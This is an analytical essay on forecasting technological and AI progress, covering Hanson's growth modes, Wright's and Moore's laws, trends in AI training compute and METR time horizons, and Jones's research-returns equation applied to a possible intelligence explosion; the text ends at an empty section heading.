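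To project the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. In the constant-elasticity model, those factors range from about 150 to 240. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

This is very little evidence for such a dramatic forecast, because there have been only two transitions between modes of economic growth, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson got a third factor by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, although brain size isn't a measure of output. The simple sum fits the same history almost as well, but its projected doubling times range from less than three weeks to four years.

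Hanson's projection also changed as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message announcing an early version, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time measured in days, and Hanson claims there only that history "weakly suggests" such a growth mode.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. World output rose 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the sum-of-exponentials model and only 22-fold from the constant-elasticity model, which Hanson prefers. The constant-elasticity model estimated the doubling time of the industrial mode almost perfectly, at 6.4 years, but placed the middle of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

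If 2020 was the middle of the transition, the model's growth rate at that date is the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. But according to World Bank figures, output grew about 2.65% a year between 2015 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic recession, and at that rate it takes 26 years to double. The gradual transition in Hanson's data may partly reflect industry spreading from one country to the next, in which case it is weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy can eventually grow.

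The early figures are too uncertain to show whether growth was hyperbolic or came in steps. Open Philanthropy points out that scholars have only rough ideas of ancient populations, based on evidence such as Chinese and Roman censuses. Researchers then calculate early output from these population figures by assuming that income per person was related to population growth in a fixed way. A twofold error in one ancient estimate could create or erase an apparent acceleration. The research group AI Impacts concludes in *Historical economic growth trends* that it is also unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

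### Moore's law, Wright's law and Sahal's result

Over periods of a few decades, costs in many industries fall roughly exponentially. Economists describe this in two well-known ways. The general form of Moore's law is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things.

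Devendra Sahal noticed that the two laws become indistinguishable if production grows exponentially. Let C be the cost of one unit and X the total number of units ever made:

C = C₀e^(−mt)

X = X₀e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Substituting this into the first removes time altogether:

C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of w = m/g. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and cost halves every four. Then w is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%. Someone with data only from this period could plot cost against either time or production and get an excellent fit.

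The two laws give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production in this example began doubling every year, cost would still halve every four years under Moore's law, but every two years under Wright's law. After a decade, cost would be about 6 times lower under Moore's law and 32 times lower under Wright's law. If production growth kept accelerating, cost would fall superexponentially under Wright's law.

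Wright's law can also create a feedback loop, in which production lowers costs and lower costs increase sales. If annual sales are proportional to C^(−e), then cumulative production X grows at a rate proportional to X^(w×e). When w × e equals 1, production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, which is Sahal's case. When w × e is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic until the market is saturated or something else runs short. With w at 0.5, growth would be hyperbolic if halving the price more than quadrupled sales.

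*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well the laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The researchers fitted each law to the data up to some date, predicted later costs and measured the error, then repeated this for other dates. This test is much stricter than the one in their 2011 paper, which judged curves on the same data used to fit them.

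Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A law based on annual production alone did worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters as well as the scale of current production. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Wright's law also had some advantage in the comparison because it predicts the cost at a given level of cumulative production, while a forecaster who wants the cost in a particular year has to predict production too.

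The researchers also tried a law that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the final comparison. When production has grown steadily, many different weightings of time and cumulative production fit the past equally well, but they produce very different forecasts once the two stop rising together.

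Sahal's explanation fit the data well. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the measured Wright's law exponents were close to m/g. Computers followed the same pattern but improved faster.

These results are consistent with the acceleration in the 2011 paper, because an acceleration as slow as the one in Kurzweil's curve would easily go unnoticed in noisy data covering a decade or two. An exponential that fits a technology well for twenty years can therefore fit poorly over a century. Even over shorter periods, forecasts quickly become uncertain. Using data for 1977–2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that solar electricity for homes would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

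### Causes behind the curves

Moore's law and Wright's law fit the same data but imply different policies. If making solar panels makes them cheaper, a government can lower the price by buying more early. If the price falls because of research that would have happened anyway, buying early will do little except cost more. The price might also fall for other reasons, and production might grow because of the lower price. In all three cases, cost can fall as a power of cumulative production.

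Hyperbolic curves have the same problem. In an appendix to their 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues derive their flexible curve from a model in which every innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last of them is complete. If all the requirements are certain to be complete by some date, performance rises hyperbolically towards that date. Improved performance does not speed up anything in the model. A hyperbola in the data is therefore not enough to show that a technology is speeding up its own development.

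The dates of changes can sometimes rule out a cause. Computing costs began to fall rapidly when electronic computers barely existed, so computers that help engineers design better computers can't explain the break in the 1940s. They might have contributed to the acceleration after 1985, but so might many other changes in those years, and the cost series alone can't show how much each contributed. Nordhaus also could not find the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

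A good test of what makes costs fall needs production or research to change for a reason unrelated to the technology's own progress, such as a war, a subsidy or a sudden shortage. If production collapses and costs keep falling at the same rate, experience can't be the main cause. Nagy and colleagues had few opportunities to check this, because annual production rarely fell by much for any of their 62 technologies.

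## Measured trends in AI inputs and capabilities

Records of cost and performance rarely show why a technology improved. For AI, researchers have estimated capabilities separately from inputs such as chips, training time and better algorithms, so we can multiply the growth rates of the inputs and check whether they explain the recent speed-up in capabilities.

### Training computation

Training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The trend predates language models, as Epoch AI finds that training computation for notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

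This growth can be split into higher spending and cheaper computation. The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold. On a log scale, spending contributes about three-quarters of the total and cheaper computation the rest.

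A training run's computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 16 months |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 20 months |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 24 months |
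| Training computation, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74–4.62 | 6 months |

The three rates multiply to 3.65, which is less than the directly measured 4.17. Epoch AI didn't know all three factors for every model, so each rate comes from a different set of models. For the models with complete data, the product of the factors grew 4.27-fold a year, which was not significantly different statistically from the direct measurement. Chips also came closer to their theoretical speed during training, by perhaps 10% a year, but Epoch AI left this out because it had figures for only 22 models.

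Spending and the physical factors describe the same growth, so multiplying one by the other would count it twice. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* links all three physical factors to the surge in AI investment. Companies with larger budgets can buy more chips, choose faster ones and run them for longer.

Progress has been less steady than the yearly averages suggest. Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold per year after that.

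Training time may be the first factor to stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training computation would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5, unless something made up for the loss. Developers could do so by using more chips.

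The supply of chips may not sustain this trend for long. If training time grows 1.4-fold a year, the hardware behind the largest runs has to grow about 3.6-fold a year to maintain fivefold growth. New computing capacity worldwide grows only 2.5-fold, so the largest runs need a share of the world's AI chips that rises by about 40% a year. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because other companies still use much of its computing power. Within a few years, the top laboratories may have such a large share that they can grow only about as fast as total production. The industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production growth would require dramatic economic changes.

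### Algorithmic efficiency, post-training and inference

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Tadepalli finds that estimates differ by an order of magnitude and uses a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. With training computation growing fivefold a year, effective compute doubles every 4.1 months at the low end of this range and every 2.3 months at the high end.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some track the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while others track the price of running a model that reaches a fixed test score. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which these prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and another in which they fell 13-fold on average.

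These prices also reflect better chips, more efficient ways of serving customers and competition between sellers. Multiplying a tenfold fall in price by a 1.5-fold improvement in chips would therefore count the improvement in chips twice. A company can also lower its price by accepting a smaller profit margin, without making its model more efficient. Tadepalli's preferred estimate starts from prices but removes hardware gains, leaving an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year.

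Developers also improve models after the main stage of training, for example by teaching them to reason step by step or use tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these post-training gains are worth another threefold increase in training computation each year. This estimate has a short history behind it, since most of the techniques researchers have studied date from 2022 and 2023. There is also a risk of double counting, because efficiency estimates that compare finished models already include post-training gains. Many of the techniques work partly by using more computation for each answer, which makes the model more expensive to run.

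The computation available for inference (running a trained model) limits how many copies of an AI system can work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this computation grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year. Their main evidence is that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. They adjust this figure upwards because it omits Google's chips and older chips that companies reuse for inference. They also assume that developers keep splitting computation between training and inference in about the same proportions.

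### The 25-fold estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse use these trends to estimate the growth of "AI research effort", measured by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. They say training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. They then assume that a tenfold increase in effective training compute lets a model of fixed ability run on a tenth of the computation. With 2.5 times as much inference computation each year, companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability.

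At this rate, AI research effort would double every 2.6 months. With Anthropic's threefold post-training gain included, it would grow 75-fold a year and double every 1.9 months.

The weakest step in the argument is from training to running costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by noting that prices for models at or above a fixed level of performance fell about 500-fold in under three years. They also cite an experiment with a simple board game, in which ten times as much training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15.

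However, one of their own notes gives a reason to expect a smaller reduction in the computation needed to run language models. Developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training data together, so a model a tenth of the size needs only a hundredth of the training computation. By this reasoning, a hundredfold gain in effective training compute reduces the computation needed to run a model tenfold, and a tenfold gain reduces it only by a factor of about 3.2. AI research effort would then grow eightfold a year, doubling every four months.

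The 25-fold estimate also depends on several other assumptions:

- Current trends continue until AI contributes as much to research as people do.
- Research receives a constant share of inference computation.
- Companies use extra computation to run more copies, not to let each copy think for longer.
- Twice as many AI researchers contribute twice as much, with no loss from duplicated work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because companies could run smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. They note that exceptional people in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

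They also write that AI's cognitive labour is growing at least 600 times faster than the human labour devoted to technological progress. This figure appears to compare yearly percentage growth, 2,400% for AI and at most 4% for people. In log points, the ratio is only about 80. At these rates, AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, so AI would still soon account for most research effort.

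Even without feedback, the growth rate of total research effort rises while AI is overtaking people and levels off afterward, as it does for any sum of a slow exponential trend and a fast one. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would go from 1% of the total to 99% in just under three years.

### When one input slows the others

Some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. Growth in computation can therefore raise measured efficiency even without new inventions. Suppose a training method's advantage over its predecessor grows 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, the advantage grows by a third each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and this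 part of the gain would stop if computation stopped growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note about their own calculation that computation and better algorithms complement each other in training, so a forecaster can't extrapolate performance over many orders of magnitude from growth in only one of them.

A fall in investment could slow several inputs at once, because the same budgets pay for training, experiments, inference and researchers. If spending on training stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. With efficiency still improving threefold a year, the doubling time of effective compute would rise from 3.1 months to 5.6 months. If half of efficiency's growth rate also depended on rising budgets, the doubling time would rise to 8.8 months.

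### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI systems can do with these inputs. Its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve for the agent's probability of success, P, on a task of length t:

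P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

P is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can do half of every kind of two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On the tasks in that set that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

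The people timed on these tasks know little about each project beforehand, much like new employees or freelancers. Someone familiar with the software might finish much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when it is scored automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

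METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones. The table compares doubling times on the two versions, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

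Doubling every 196 days is 3.6-fold growth a year, and doubling every 131 days is 6.9-fold growth. The 2019–2025 trend for the new version relies on old measurements of the earliest models because METR did not retest them.

The horizons of the latest systems have become hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

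The interval is wide partly because the test has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR has warned since May 2026 that the test is unreliable above 16 hours.

METR released a further update in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also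 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. To combine benchmarks, the index estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark that together best fit the observed results. Because some models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

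The index now includes more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. The highest score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, and by 6 points a year among models without this kind of reasoning. As with Elo ratings, a constant yearly gain in points does not show whether the underlying capability is growing exponentially.

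If the record had risen from GPT-4's score of 122 by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards, it would have reached about 161 by November 2026. The actual record is 13 points higher. This suggests that reasoning models may have brought a jump in scores as well as a steeper trend, though the newest models may instead be above the current trend.

### Why capabilities improved faster

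Growth in computation does not explain the speed-up, because training computation has grown at a roughly constant rate since 2020 and growth in new chip capacity slowed sharply after 2023. Either something else began to contribute more, or the way researchers measure capabilities made progress look faster.

Changes in measurement explain part of the recent speedup in METR's time-horizon trend. Time horizons doubled about 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023, they have doubled 2.2 times a year on the original tasks and 2.8 times a year on the new ones. More than half of the speedup therefore appears only with the new tasks. On the original tasks, the uncertainty interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate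 for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR considers the new task set an improvement, so the faster trend is not necessarily a mistake. The speed-up since 2024 also appears on both task sets.

A more basic problem is that equal ratios of human time may not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

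Models passed through this easy range during the first two years of the fast trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. But progress remained fast afterwards. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which means the horizon doubled about every 113 days. So Fithian's finding could help explain the start of the fast trend, but not its continuation.

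Other measurement errors affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth rate. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, whereas horizons have doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how the trend is affected by uncertainty in the time humans take to complete tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down without changing slope. The slope would change if METR's most skilled testers had worked on the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check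 this.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, is the strongest candidate for a new source of progress. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is central to the reasoning models that appeared in September 2024, so the timing fits. METR's November results are also consistent with this explanation, since models did best on work that is easy to check.

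Scaling up reinforcement learning had a more gradual effect than some people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs of this kind might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without a very large jump.

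The extra growth from reinforcement learning could be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of training computation and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold. Its share would rise fivefold a year and reach 100% in less than three years, after which it could grow no faster than the total. If reinforcement learning were the only cause of the speed-up, we would expect the trend to slow as its share approached 100%, unless developers also learned to use it more efficiently.

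Feedback from AI-assisted research would instead keep raising the growth rate as models improve. But it can't explain how the speed-up began. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, after the faster trends had started. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe progress over the past few years as rapid but largely steady. In their view, the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

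Feedback could have contributed much more during 2026, as AI took on a larger share of research. Reinforcement learning and a change of tasks therefore seem to explain the faster trend up to 2025 better than they explain the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic in late 2026. Public capability scores can't separate these causes, because AI-assisted researchers may also have improved reinforcement learning.

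### If computation grows more slowly

The effect of a slowdown depends on how much of the progress came from computation. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to computation. The table applies this split to the doubling time of 131 days and shows how long the horizon would take to rise from 12 hours to a working month (about 167 hours).

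| Yearly growth in training computation | If algorithms keep improving at the same rate | If algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as now | Doubles every 131 days; 16 months to a working month | The same |
| 2.2-fold, half the current growth rate | Doubles every 180 days; 22 months | Doubles every 262 days; 33 months |
| None | Doubles every 285 days; 36 months | No further growth |

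The link between computation and algorithms matters most when growth in computation stops completely. The split between them is also uncertain, and Tadepalli allows the share due to algorithms to range from 31% to 71%. If computation were fixed and algorithmic progress unaffected, the horizon would double every 423 days with a 31% share and every 185 days with a 71% share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include a similar slowdown in the moderate scenario of their ten-year forecast. They expect power supplies and other limits to cap further growth in the largest training runs at about 10,000-fold over the decade, an average of 2.5-fold a year. They assume that algorithmic efficiency slows in the same proportion, for a total gain of about 1,000-fold, and that inference computation also grows 10,000-fold. AI research effort then grows 100 billion-fold, or about 12.6-fold a year, and doubles every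 3.3 months instead of every 2.6.

If running costs instead fall only with the square root of effective training compute, as their note on language models suggests, growth is about 5.6-fold a year, a doubling time of 4.8 months. Both figures exclude any speed-up from using AI to find better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such feedback could more than make up for the slowdown in computation, but only if extra research effort keeps producing large enough improvements.

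## How much progress extra research effort buys

AI systems that do research can keep speeding up AI progress only if their extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists model this trade-off with a standard equation, because whole economies may also need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

### Jones's equation

Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. In the notation that Tadepalli uses, A is the level of technology and R is research labour:

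dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the yearly improvement in the technology. In work on AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. The constant δ sets the overall pace and depends on the units of A and R.

The exponent λ describes how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases yearly progress by only 41%. *Estimating Idea Production* cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

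The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, as in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model.

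Now suppose that research labour grows at a constant rate n. R^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The growth rate g rises if λn is larger than βg and falls if it is smaller, so it settles where the two are equal:

g = λn/β

Steady growth in research labour therefore leads to steady growth in technology. If research labour grows at 10% a year and λ is twice β, technology grows at 20% a year. If research labour stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

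The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. When research labour grows at a steady rate, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate, and technology grows r times as fast. Technology therefore doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

### AI as the research labour

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. If their algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to A, so R = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

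dA/dt = δk^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

g = δk^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β (so r is greater than 1), the growth rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic for as long as the equation holds. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the growth of the AI workforce, and progress slows.

The threshold for r is 1 because each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes less time despite the extra work.

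Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the two main outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". Even in a fizzle, progress could jump to a much higher pace before slowing down, because AI taking over the research would suddenly add many more researchers.

Research labour may not grow in exact proportion to A. If it grows in proportion to A^s, acceleration requires r × s to be greater than 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their version, s depends on how much AI capabilities increase when algorithms improve, and on how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.

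If running costs fall only with the square root of effective training compute, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in their note on language models, s is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. But a company could also use better algorithms to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so gains in capability could be worth more than the same gains in numbers. Tadepalli adds the separate condition that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough.

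### Falling research productivity in chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It compares research effort with progress in several fields, including computer chips. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, so research productivity in chips fell by a factor of about 18.

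The same figures imply that r is about 5, although they may seem to suggest a value far below 1. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21.5 times while yearly research effort doubled only 4.2 times, so each doubling of density took about 14% more effort than the previous one. If chips had supplied the research labour themselves, each doubling of density would have doubled that labour, far more than the 14% increase needed.

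Research productivity falls whenever β is above 0 and research effort is growing steadily, but r is above 1 as long as β is smaller than λ. So ideas can get harder to find for decades in a field where fully automated research would still accelerate.

The value for chips doesn't apply to AI. As Chan and colleagues explain, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chips would probably have improved less if only the number of researchers had grown. The value also varies greatly between fields. Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and its own attempt to replicate this gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling cumulative research effort makes the economy only 25% more productive.

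### Estimates for software

If software progress and research effort have both grown steadily, r for software is the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure. The table shows the main estimates, with 90% intervals except for chess, where the interval is roughly 95%.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval or range | Measure of research effort |
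|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Published papers |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Published papers |
| Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 | Researchers in the field |

The chess estimate, from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production*, is based on the best data. Developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate the rating gain from each improvement they adopt. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains for 2013 to 2024 into equivalent savings in computation. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their estimate is a little below 1, but the data don't rule out a value above 1.

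The estimate of r also depends on how ratings are converted into computation. It would be 1.37 if each doubling of efficiency added 60 rating points, instead of the 99 assumed.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision and language models. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they assumed software had improved at a constant rate. They started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and used this rate to narrow it. They measured research effort by counting papers in a publications database, using its subject labels. The same method gave a very wide interval for r in reinforcement learning, from 0.38 to 2.71.

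Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of carrying information past some of a network's layers, which draw heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill could have counted computer vision papers too, but many of those have nothing to do with language models. A narrow count can also make r look lower, because a new field starts with few researchers and its paper count can grow much faster than a broad one.

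The range of 1 to 4 comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They compared how fast software efficiency had grown in several fields with how fast the number of researchers had grown. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, they found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months and the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months. The 8-month figure leaves out improvements made after training, and the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running efficiency.

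These fields may not be typical of software. Forethought also cites a study of how well algorithms in general handle very large problems. Nearly half of the algorithm families it covered barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency at least once a year on average. Researchers tend to estimate r in fields with fast progress, so a future kind of AI that relies on different algorithms might have a lower r.

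The data have a more basic problem. Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), but they found that often no available measure does. Bloom and colleagues had similar trouble when they wanted to study the falling price of light, because they could not work out how to add up all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

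### How growing computation may inflate the estimates

Research labour and computation for experiments have grown together in AI. An estimate based only on labour therefore overstates how much researchers contributed, because some of the progress came from having more chips.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how much r can depend on whether computation counts as a research input. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, or 2.3-fold, and its spending on computation grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimate that training efficiency for language models improved by 1.1 log points a year, or threefold. Dividing this progress by the growth in staff alone gives an r of 1.29. If computation also counts as an input, with two-thirds of the weight, inputs grew by 1.15 log points a year and r falls to 0.96.

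This comparison leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also relies on. Staff and computation have probably grown more slowly at universities, so including academic research would reduce the measured growth in inputs and raise r. Nobody has good historical data on how much computation academics used.

The measured progress may also depend on growing computation, because some methods help large models more than small ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

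Tadepalli cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of how large this effect could be. The innovations they could account for between 2012 and 2023 made training at the largest scale about 6,930 times as efficient. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Counting only the factor of 2.6 would cut the growth rate of efficiency by about nine-tenths and reduce any estimate of r by the same proportion.

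That correction is almost certainly too large. AI companies already have enormous numbers of chips, and even if they bought no more, their researchers could keep finding methods that work best at the scale they have. The correct r for a period of fixed computation is therefore probably between a tenth of the uncorrected estimate and the full estimate, but the data are not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

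Most estimates of r could be too low because they leave out post-training improvements. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 because they estimate that efficiency, research staff and experimental computation have each grown roughly threefold a year. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency has improved tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. With inputs still growing threefold, that would imply an r of 2.1.

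### The 17-month calculation

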